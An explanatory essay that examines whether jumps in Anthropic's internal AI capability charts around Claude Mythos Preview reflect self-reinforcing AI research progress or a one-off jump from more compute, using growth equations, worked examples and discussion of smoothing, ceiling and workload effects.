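# Jumps in AI capability measures: self-reinforcing progress or the arrival of a larger model

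## The charts and the two readings of them

Researchers track what AI systems can do with capability measures, such as the share of tasks a system completes, its score on an index that combines many tests, or the speed-up it achieves on a fixed program. Some of these measures stay level for months, rise sharply when a new model arrives, and level off again. There are two competing explanations for this pattern. On the feedback reading, better models speed up the development of the next models. On the outside-jump reading, a company trained a larger model because it had more computing power, and the new model raised the measures once without speeding up later progress.

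The dispute grew out of *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic claims that AI already speeds up its development work, and it published internal data in support, but it does not claim to have reached recursive self-improvement. Claude Mythos Preview stands out in those data. Anthropic's researchers were using the model by March 2026, and the company announced it in April.

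### Four internal measures

One chart shows how much code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of only suggesting snippets for an engineer to paste, and climbed more steeply in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include the first year of the climb; the body gives 2024.) Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR giving his own opinion, puts output at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. Output per person therefore more than doubled in the quarter when Mythos Preview came into use inside the company, and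 grew by a further 38% in the next quarter.

That does not make the engineers 8 times as productive. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count doesn't measure quality. Kwa points out that coding is perhaps half of a researcher's job, that Claude may use more lines than a human would for the same function, and that people now produce software they would never have bothered to write by hand. His central guess is that coding agents multiply a researcher's total output by about 2.5. The denominator is also a little odd, because it includes everyone who has authored code in the past twelve months, even a salesperson who takes up coding.

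The second measure is the success rate of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run code for a user. A session is one stretch of work with the tool. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the hardest of four grades of task, open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that from September 2025 to May 2026, the rate rose from under 80% to about 90% on trivial tasks, from 65% to 90% on routine ones, from under 40% to over 80% on substantial ones, and from under 20% to 76% on open-ended ones.

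These are real working sessions, so the mix of tasks depends on what engineers hand over, and Anthropic warns that changes in that mix can move the success rate in the short run. It is hard to guess which way this biases the trend. Engineers who trust a model more may give it harder work, which would hide part of the gain, but they may also have learned which requests it handles well, which would exaggerate the gain. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so the easier grades would have to level off somewhere above 90% on either reading.

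The third measure holds the task fixed. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Of the four measures, this is the cleanest measure of the model itself because it doesn't depend on the habits or workload of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be taken as a speed-up of real training.

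For the fourth measure, Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour during an open-ended investigation with Claude, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The sessions took place from January to March 2026. Each model saw only the work before that moment and proposed a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended then decided whether the model's step or the human's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64%, a difference of about 17 moments. Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results can therefore be used to compare models, but the 64% figure does not mean that Mythos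 Preview has better research judgement than the people who use it.

Anthropic chose the measures and collected the data for all of these figures, and Claude did the judging in two of the four cases. The company also had a commercial interest in the result. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates the essay to 4 June, days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that more AI-written code shows the technology is helpful, which falls short of "a great leap".

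### From the charts to a claim about acceleration

The charts show how much work people do with Claude, or how well Claude does it, but the essay's larger claim is about how this affects AI progress. Anthropic writes that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, a conservative reading of the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". It reasons that, in that case, people would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, while Claude handles the rest, so each person would steer far more work than before. Anthropic cautions that the trends may turn out to be S-curves that are about to flatten, or that the supply of chips and electricity may limit the pace of progress. Speeding up one stage of a process also tends to move the bottleneck to another, as Anthropic found when its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude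 produced it.

Separating the level of capability from its rate of growth makes the dispute clearer. The level is how capable systems are now, and the rate is how fast that level is rising. A new model can raise the level without changing the rate, or it can change both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that on three of four metrics, reasoning models (which produce a long chain of working before they answer) brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

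A critic of the essay, in a short online comment, put Anthropic's claim into the form of an equation. Engineers write code faster, so the company develops the next Claude faster, so coding becomes faster still. In this chain the height of each chart stands for the rate of progress. But the same height also measures how capable the current model is. If one number stands for both, the rate is proportional to the level:

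$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C(t) = C(0)\,e^{kt}$$

Here C is the level of capability, t is time and k is a constant. Capability grows exponentially, so the higher it is, the faster it rises.

The equation is the critic's and does not appear in Anthropic's essay. By "compounding", the company commits itself only to the weaker claim that gains help bring about further gains in some proportion. The equation also suits some of the charts better than others. Code merged per day could plausibly stand for the pace of development, but a 52-fold speed-up on a test program or a 64% win rate in a judging exercise measures only the model. For the pace to change, someone has to use the better model on work that limits how soon the next one arrives. The real disagreement is over whether that happens, which none of the four charts measures.

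### The argument for an outside jump

The critic's alternative depends on where computing power comes from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given capability, so if a better method needs a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic explained the same arithmetic to investors in a video of November 2026, which Willison (2026) transcribed. After a fourfold improvement in method, the company can use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to need 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would once have needed 400.

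In economics, a change is exogenous if its cause lies outside the process under study. Calling the arrival of Mythos Preview exogenous means claiming that the AI-assisted work in the charts did not make it come sooner. The critic, who presents this as a contrarian interpretation, argues for it as follows.

1. The charts show a step at Mythos Preview. Its arrival dwarfs every other change, with a plateau on either side.
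2. Mythos Preview used far more training compute than earlier models, and that is why it is so much more capable. The critic only bets on this and cites no figures.
3. Data centres come online at their own pace. A developer needs code and research to make good use of new hardware, but ten times as many lines of code will not open a data centre any sooner.
4. To a first approximation, then, training compute is all that matters for capability, and the quantities on the charts did not feed back into progress. Faster coding was an effect of the better model and did little to hasten the next one.
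5. The rise looks partly gradual because moving averages smooth the session success rate, and because people need time to learn to use a new model fully.

The first premise fairly describes the step in the charts, but the plateau is less obvious. Code per engineer rose by 38% in the quarter after the big jump, so the critic needs the fifth premise, particularly the claim that staff learn slowly, to explain the continued rise. The second premise is a guess about the model's scale, which the essay does not give. If Anthropic got most of the improvement from better methods at a similar scale, a larger model would not explain the jump.

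The third premise is hard to deny as stated, but it covers only the physical half of effective compute, so the fourth does not follow from it without further argument. Researchers with faster tools might raise algorithmic efficiency while the number of chips stays fixed. Anthropic told its investors to expect this, and to expect that Claude would eventually find such improvements by itself. The critic's best answer is that researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also use compute.

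Explaining one jump does not rule out feedback. Even if Mythos Preview owed everything to a larger stock of chips, it could still speed up the work on its successor, and charts that end in the second quarter of 2026 stop too early to show whether it did. Later evidence has gone against the simplest form of the critic's case. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that the public models alone would fit a step at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, but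 argues that newer, unreleased models make that explanation untenable. Outsiders cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Why a forecaster cares

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, asks whether it was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The answer matters a good deal to forecasters. In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, a figure that Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author says that if the figure were right, he would radically shorten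 his timelines, meaning his estimates of how long it will take for far more powerful AI to arrive.

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and a milestone is 40 points away, which would take four years at that pace. A new model then adds 6 points at once. If the old pace resumes, as on the outside-jump reading, the milestone arrives in 3.4 years, and the forecaster makes a single revision, moving the date about seven months earlier. If the rate also doubles at the jump, the remaining 34 points take 1.7 years. On the feedback reading, the milestone arrives even sooner, because the rate keeps rising with the level of the index.

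## The curves that feedback and an outside jump would each produce

The critic's equation makes the rate of progress proportional to the level of capability, so doubling the level exactly doubles the rate. The link could also be weaker or stronger than that. Economists usually allow for this by raising the level to a power, p:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^{p}$$

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the possible values of p in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If p is 0, C drops out of the right-hand side, so there is no feedback and capability rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up as capability rises, but less than proportionally. At p = ½, for example, capability grows roughly with the square of time. At p = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of progress, and the curve reaches infinity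 at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation must stop fitting before that date.

On linear axes the curve bends upwards for every p above 0, so p = 0.8 and p = 1.2 look similar over a short stretch. They are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. The slope on that axis is the growth rate, dC/dt divided by C, which equals kC^(p−1). The line flattens over time if p is below 1, stays straight if p is 1, and steepens if p is above 1.

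Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of computers, writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down (p is about 0.4). If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after 8 months (p is about 1.4). The boundary between slowing down and speeding up is when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes 2 months.

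AI does all the research in each version, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration. The workforce also has to grow faster than the research gets harder. Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

On the outside-jump reading, C does not affect its own rate of growth. Capability rises by some amount g each year, and once, at time t*, it gains an extra J:

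$$C(t) = \begin{cases} C(0) + gt & \text{before } t^{*} \\ C(0) + gt + J & \text{after } t^{*} \end{cases}$$

On plain axes this gives two parallel lines, the second higher than the first by J.

Feedback may still follow such a jump. Suppose capability stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year, and then a new data centre lifts it to 150. It keeps rising by 10 a year if there is no feedback, but by 15 a year with feedback at p = 1, because the larger model also does more of the research. An outside jump is a very good test of feedback because something other than AI-assisted research has changed the level, and anyone can then see whether the rate changes too.

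### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

Plotting a capability measure on a logarithmic axis can't settle whether p is above 1, because the answer depends on the measure's units. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, so p looks like 0 on that scale.

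*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines capability as the exponential of the ECI. Each year's gain of 14 points then multiplies capability by e^14, or about 1.2 million. The models and their scores are the same, but now the growth is exponential and p looks like 1.

Neither choice is a mistake. Epoch AI describes the scale of the index as arbitrary and warns that other quantities need not rise in a straight line when the index does. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, so the time horizon grows exponentially when the index rises in a straight line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls the two graphs "essentially the same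 picture with a transformed y-axis" and argues that neither really measures capability.

The same problem affects success rates. Ord compares a system's success rate with the average time between its failures. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the success rate rises by 5 points and then by 2.5, which looks like a plateau. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 to 40, which looks exponential. Any steadily rising curve is straight on some scale and bends upwards on another. An upward bend is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless there is an independent reason to prefer the scale.

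Exponential growth also doesn't require feedback, even on an agreed scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010. A company can multiply its compute by the same factor every year simply by spending more.

A useful test for feedback is whether the growth rate rises with the level while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They define it first for algorithmic efficiency, which is measured in compute and so has a more natural unit than an index of capability.

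Their model still needs a measure of capability, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. But the choice of scale doesn't change the strength of this loop. If Epoch AI doubled every score, each gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points, and each point would help research half as much. The strength is hard to measure because no AI company has kept its inputs fixed. Staff and chips have grown while algorithms have improved, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened if those inputs had stayed fixed.

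### Feedback also produces steps

The equations so far give smooth curves, but feedback can also produce sudden steps, so the shape of a rise is not enough to tell feedback from an outside jump. Ord illustrates this with a microphone too close to a speaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound and sends it back louder, but the sound needs time to cross the room. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second each. People hear a smooth howl because the steps are so short.

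In AI development, one cycle of the feedback loop can take months or years, because a better training method does not help with research until someone has trained a model with it and researchers have started to use that model. Outsiders can usually measure capability only when a company releases a model. Measured capability would therefore rise in steps whether the cause was feedback or an outside jump, and any difference would be in the size and timing of later steps.

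Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals. In the first case, each release adds 4 points to an index, except the third, which adds 8 because of an outside jump. In the second case, feedback makes each gain 1.3 times as large as the last, and there is no outside jump.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside jump: gain | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside jump: total | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
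| Feedback: gain | 4 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Feedback: total | 4 | 9.2 | 16 | 24.8 | 36.2 |

After three releases, both totals are 16. The individual gains differ, but not by much compared with the error in a real index. Epoch AI, for example, gives the model o1-mini a 90% interval from 133 to 138, which is 5 points wide. The two totals differ by 1.2 points at the second release and by 4.8 at the fourth. The gap is well above 5 points only at the fifth release, when it reaches about 12. An analyst may therefore have to wait for two more releases to tell whether the third reflected feedback or an outside jump.

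The example is also simpler than real cases, because it compares a single jump with feedback strong enough to make every gain larger. Weaker feedback might produce equal gains of 4 points each time, which would look exactly like steady progress from outside causes. An outside change can also resemble feedback. If the company doubles the pace at which it adds compute, and so gains 8 points from every release after the second, the total after five releases is 32, which is much closer to the feedback total of 36 than to the single-jump total of 24.

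### When one gain leads to a larger one

The factor of 1.3 is an assumption, and it could as easily be 0.9. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what determines it. The model adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In Burtsev's version, an improvement in AI reproduces if it raises the productivity of later research by more than using up easy discoveries lowers it.

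He measures capability, x, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Its rate of growth is:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, which comes from outside the loop. The function f(x) falls as capability rises and further progress gets harder. The exponential term represents the feedback. It depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes time τ to speed up research. Without feedback, Φ is 0 and this term equals 1.

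From this equation, he derives the reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity. The fraction χ is the share of that benefit left after human review, safety checks, experiments and the other steps needed to turn a promising result into a working successor. The hardening rate σ is how much the same improvement raises the difficulty of further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 2.6%, but these steps halve the benefit to 1.3%. If further progress also becomes 1% harder, R is 1.3 and the gains amplify. If it becomes 2% harder, R is 0.65 and the gains die away.

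The baseline r does not appear in the formula for R. A company that hires more researchers or buys more chips makes progress faster, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner, and in this simple model the two effects cancel. Burtsev notes that more compute could also strengthen the feedback or shorten the development cycle, which would change R or the delay, so the cancellation may not hold outside his simplest case.

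The delay sets a speed limit. When research is very fast, the effect of a small improvement grows at a rate that approaches

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With R at 1.3 and a delay of half a year, the limit is 30% growth per half-year, at which the effect doubles in about 1.3 years. More researchers and chips can't push growth past this limit unless they also raise R or shorten the delay. The gains in the release example grow at exactly this limit if each release is one pass through the loop.

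When research is slow, amplification is far slower than the limit. If R is still 1.3 and the delay is still half a year, but progress at the current pace makes research only about 20% harder each year, Burtsev's approximate formula gives a doubling time of about 13 years, which is too slow to see in a chart that covers 18 months.

Burtsev therefore concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A system with a reproduction number (R) above 1 may amplify too slowly to notice, and money, people and chips can produce rapid growth while R is below 1. In Burtsev's model, the faster growth that METR found in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models is compatible with R above or below 1. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how much each generation of models helped with the next and how much harder the research became.

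Feedback can matter even when the reproduction number, R, stays below 1. In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, capability gets halfway to the limit of the current approach in 24 years and 80% of the way in 96. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, it takes about 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, R rises a little above 1 for a while and falls back below it before the halfway mark, and capability reaches the two marks after about 13 and 25 years. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and picked the strength of the feedback for illustration, because nobody has measured it. The times are not forecasts, but the simulations show that AI could speed up its own development a good deal without ever amplifying itself in the strict sense.

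The delay also affects when feedback from Claude Mythos Preview should appear. Burtsev treats half a year as a plausible delay. Anthropic's staff were already using the model in March 2026, so a half-year delay from then would put the first effect on later models at around September. A rise in the company's charts before then would be weak evidence that Mythos Preview had already improved its successors.

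### Larger steps or shorter gaps

AI can help make the next model better or finish it sooner. An analyst who looks only at the gain per release will miss the second effect. Suppose each release adds 4 points, but development time falls by about 23% each time, from 6 months to 4.6, 3.6, 2.7 and 2.1. The company completes five releases in 19 months instead of the 30 they would take at 6 months each.

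Ord calls the time one trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which depends on both how long a trip takes and how much it increases capability. A loop that doubles capability in a one-second trip has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second trip, but half the generation time. The difference matters because only a shrinking generation time can produce the infinite growth in finite time that the smooth equation gives when p is above 1.

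To see why, take p = 2 and start with a capability of 1. In the smooth equation with k = 1, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose the system improves only once per generation, each time adding the square of its current level. Capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. The series grows faster than any exponential, but every number in it is finite. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however strong the feedback is.

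Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many generations, so the gaps between them must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Gaps of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Gaps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a smooth model in which a discovery helps research only after a fixed deployment delay. Any delay above zero prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

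AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. According to Ord, designing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades, designing a better pretraining process takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. But the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes a model better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of the important loops can approach zero.

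If the generation time does hit a floor, feedback no longer implies a curve that steepens for ever. Ord describes an initial exponential at the pace of human research, a period in which AI shortens the loop and the growth rate climbs, a faster exponential at the pace of machines, and then a plateau. On a logarithmic axis, the first three phases look like a straight line that bends into a steeper one. An outside change of pace, such as a permanently larger budget, could produce much the same shape. To tell the two apart, we would want to know whether the time needed to develop a model had fallen, and whether AI was the reason. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

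### Feedback that runs out

Feedback can also produce a single jump with no lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will cause growth spurts.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes, and that the compute costs of the two add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so the overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two parts as follows:

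$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, so total resource use is 2 and overall efficiency is 0.5. AI can improve A₂ but not A₁. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, total resource use falls to 1.1 and overall efficiency rises to 0.91. Another tenfold improvement reduces resource use only to 1.01 and raises efficiency to 0.99. Overall efficiency can never exceed 1, however much AI improves the second process, because the first process still uses 1 unit of resources.

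The effect is the same if the improvable part can improve only a little. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as when making a finished model cheaper to run, and least where checking takes many, as with new model architectures. If that is right, progress could stall on the parts where AI helps least.

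Such a spurt can look very much like an outside jump. Efficiency is flat until AI is good enough to help, rises sharply when AI starts work on the improvable part, and levels off when that part no longer matters much. In the release example, outside progress adds a steady 4 points per release. Suppose that at the third release, AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, adding another 4 points. Index points have tended to follow the logarithm of effective compute, so the next two tenfold improvements would add only about 0.6 and 0.1 points. The gains are then 4, 4, 8, 4.6 and 4.1, for a total of 24.7 after five releases, compared with 24 for an outside jump. No existing index is precise enough to detect the difference.

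Later capability scores alone therefore can't distinguish a spurt from an outside jump. The inputs are more informative, because a spurt requires AI-assisted efficiency improvements before the better model appears, while the critic's version of an outside jump requires a large increase in training compute. A spurt could repeat if AI learned to improve the first process as well, whereas another outside jump would have to wait for more hardware.

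Feedback runs out in a similar way in Burtsev's model. In his simulations, progress gets harder as capability approaches the limit of the current research approach. If the limit is 1, the hardening rate is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point and 20 at 90% of the way. Even strong feedback eventually can't offset the added difficulty, and R drops below 1. A scientific breakthrough can then raise the limit, which makes progress easier again and immediately raises R. Capability could therefore grow in several feedback-driven bursts, with slower periods in between. If humans discovered a new approach entirely on their own, the jump would have an outside cause, but feedback could still be responsible for much of the growth that followed.

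### Expected steps after a jump

The examples in this table assume five releases. Development times stay the same unless the table gives them.

| Process | Size of later steps | Spacing of later steps | Example: points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside jump | Return to their earlier size | Unchanged | 4, 4, 8, 4, 4 |
| Lasting outside change of pace | Stay at the new size | Unchanged if the extra resources go into larger models | 4, 4, 8, 8, 8 |
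| Feedback with R below 1 | Shrink if outside inputs stay fixed, but can hold steady if those inputs grow | Can stay the same | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6 |
| Self-amplifying feedback, fixed generation time | Each larger than the last | Unchanged | 4, 5.2, 6.8, 8.8, 11.4 |
| Self-amplifying feedback, shrinking generation time | Can stay the same | Shorter each time, until the generation time reaches its floor | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, after 6, 4.6, 3.6, 2.7 and 2.1 months |
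| Feedback that runs out | Large for a while, then close to their earlier size | Can shorten during the spurt, then stops shortening | 4, 4, 8, 4.6, 4.1 |

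## Why a sudden jump can look gradual

The examples so far treated each release as a clean step, but charts of real work rarely show one, even when a single model caused the whole change. The critic of Anthropic's essay attributes this to moving averages and slow learning. Averaging blurs the record of a jump that has already happened. Slow learning delays the effect itself, so even perfect daily data would show a slope. Either could make a jump caused by a new model look like self-reinforcing progress, but each can explain only a limited amount of slope.

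### Averages over weeks and quarters

A trailing moving average replaces each day's value with the mean of the last w days. Suppose a success rate jumps from L to H. After s days, s of the w days in the window fall after the jump, so until the window has passed the jump completely, the chart reads:

$$L + (H - L)\,\frac{s}{w}$$

A trailing average turns a sudden jump into a straight ramp as long as the averaging window. On open-ended tasks, the success rate of Claude Code sessions at Anthropic rose from 26% to 76% in six months. If the whole rise had happened overnight, an eight-week average would have been 38.5% after two weeks, 51% after four and 63.5% after six. The ramp's shape depends on how the analyst averages. If staff ran twice as many sessions after the jump, and the average pooled all sessions in the window instead of giving each day equal weight, it would be 59% after four weeks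 instead of 51%.

The critic says the success-rate lines are moving averages, but Anthropic's caption doesn't mention an averaging window. Anthropic did use a 7-day rolling average for another chart, of how long Claude Code works in a single turn, but it may not have done the same here. A 7-day window would spread a sudden jump over no more than a week, so spreading one over six months would require a six-month window.

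Averaging has more effect when there are several jumps. The success-rate chart marks Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, internal access to Mythos Preview, the release of Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7. If three models arrived eight weeks apart and each raised the success rate by about 17 points, an eight-week average would join the three steps into one straight line, 24 weeks long, from 26% to 76%. The line would look like steady progress, but it would come from three ordinary releases with equal gains, which is not what the critic has in mind.

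Each bar in the code chart is an average over one quarter. Kwa reads the last three as 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times the baseline. A single jump from 2.5 to 8 would produce all three if the new level held for the last 60% of the first quarter of 2026, since 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8. The 38% growth in the second quarter therefore doesn't prove that staff were still learning to use Mythos Preview, because they could already have reached the new level in the first quarter.

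But this explanation requires the jump to happen in the first week of February, so that it covers 60% of the quarter. The essay gives no date for internal access to Mythos Preview, and the staff poll shows only that researchers were using the model in March. If they got it on 1 March and their output jumped the same day, the first-quarter bar would be about 4.4, well below 5.8. In that case, something else must have raised output earlier in the quarter. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, is an obvious candidate, but quarterly bars can't separate the effects of two models that arrived so close together.

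An eight-week ramp in a smoothed line could be a sudden jump averaged over eight weeks, or it could be eight weeks of steady improvement in the daily data. The critic's point about smoothing therefore answers the objection that the rise looks too gradual for a jump, but it isn't evidence that a jump occurred.

An analyst can check whether smoothing made a sudden jump look gradual. A trailing average can't start to rise before the jump, and it stops rising once the window has passed the jump. If the success rate began to climb before anyone at Anthropic had the new model, or kept climbing long after the window had passed, averaging wasn't the reason. Averaging also can't turn a steady trend into a plateau, because the moving average of a straight line has the same slope and only lags by about half the window.

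### A scale that ends at 100%

A success rate can also plateau, climb and plateau again when nothing has jumped. Converting the rate into odds, the number of successes per failure, shows why. The odds are 0.35 at a 26% success rate and 3.2 at 76%, about nine times as high. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, has no upper limit, and it increases by 2.2 as the success rate rises from 26% to 76%. Starting from 88%, the same gain in log-odds raises the success rate to only 98.5%, because there are few failures left to remove.

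Suppose a model's underlying ability, measured in log-odds, rises by 2.2 every six months without any change of pace:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Success rate | 4% | 26% | 76% | 97% | 99.6% |

The pace in this example never changes, but the success rate gains 22 points, then 50, then 21, then 3. Someone who saw only the second row might wrongly conclude that an exceptional model arrived between months 6 and 12, or that AI had begun to speed up AI research because the gains more than doubled.

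Comparing the four grades of task gives a partial check on the ceiling's effect. If the ceiling were the only reason the easier grades rose less, all four should have gained about the same amount in log-odds. The rates that *RSI Is the New AGI* reports for September 2025 to May 2026 imply gains of roughly 0.8 on trivial tasks, 1.6 on routine ones, 1.8 on substantial ones and 2.5 on open-ended ones. The hardest tasks improved most even in log-odds, so the ceiling explains only part of the difference.

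The true ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Real sessions have similar problems, such as users who change their minds halfway through. If at most 95% of sessions could count as successes, the gains in log-odds would be about 1.2, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.7, which are closer together. Anthropic writes that it has not yet seen the curve bend for any capability it can measure, but the curves for trivial and routine tasks are at 90% and have little room left to rise.

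Code merged per engineer and the speed-up on the fixed training program have no ceiling at 100%, so none of this applies to them, and a plateau on either chart needs a different explanation.

AI researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score often created the abruptness. For example, a ten-step task might count as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time then completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The score for the whole task rises sharply even though the steps improve smoothly. When Schaeffer and colleagues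 rescored models with measures that give partial credit, many of the apparent jumps became smooth curves.

However, Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their training loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) fell below a threshold, even when scored on a continuous scale. A sudden rise can be real, but it is worth checking whether it still appears with a different score.

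Anthropic's session success rate resembles the all-or-nothing scores in that debate, because a session that needed one correction doesn't count as a success. If an open-ended session consisted of ten independent steps that all had to go right, a rise from 26% to 76% would require each step's reliability to rise from about 87% to 97%. That is a large improvement, which removes more than three-quarters of the errors, but it looks much less like the arrival of a different kind of system than the jump in the session success rate does.

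### Changing workloads and an AI judge

A shift to harder tasks can hide an improvement completely. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 80% of its tasks are routine. Its overall success rate is 80%. The next model succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones, so engineers give it more hard tasks, which now make up half of the total. The overall rate drops to 77.5%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

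Anthropic avoids the simplest version of this problem by plotting the four grades separately, but the mix of tasks can still change within a grade. One of Anthropic's examples of an open-ended task began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. An engineer with a weaker model might never have started that session. If staff try the new model first on familiar problems and only later on ones like this, the success rate will jump, fall, and then rise again as later models get better at the harder work.

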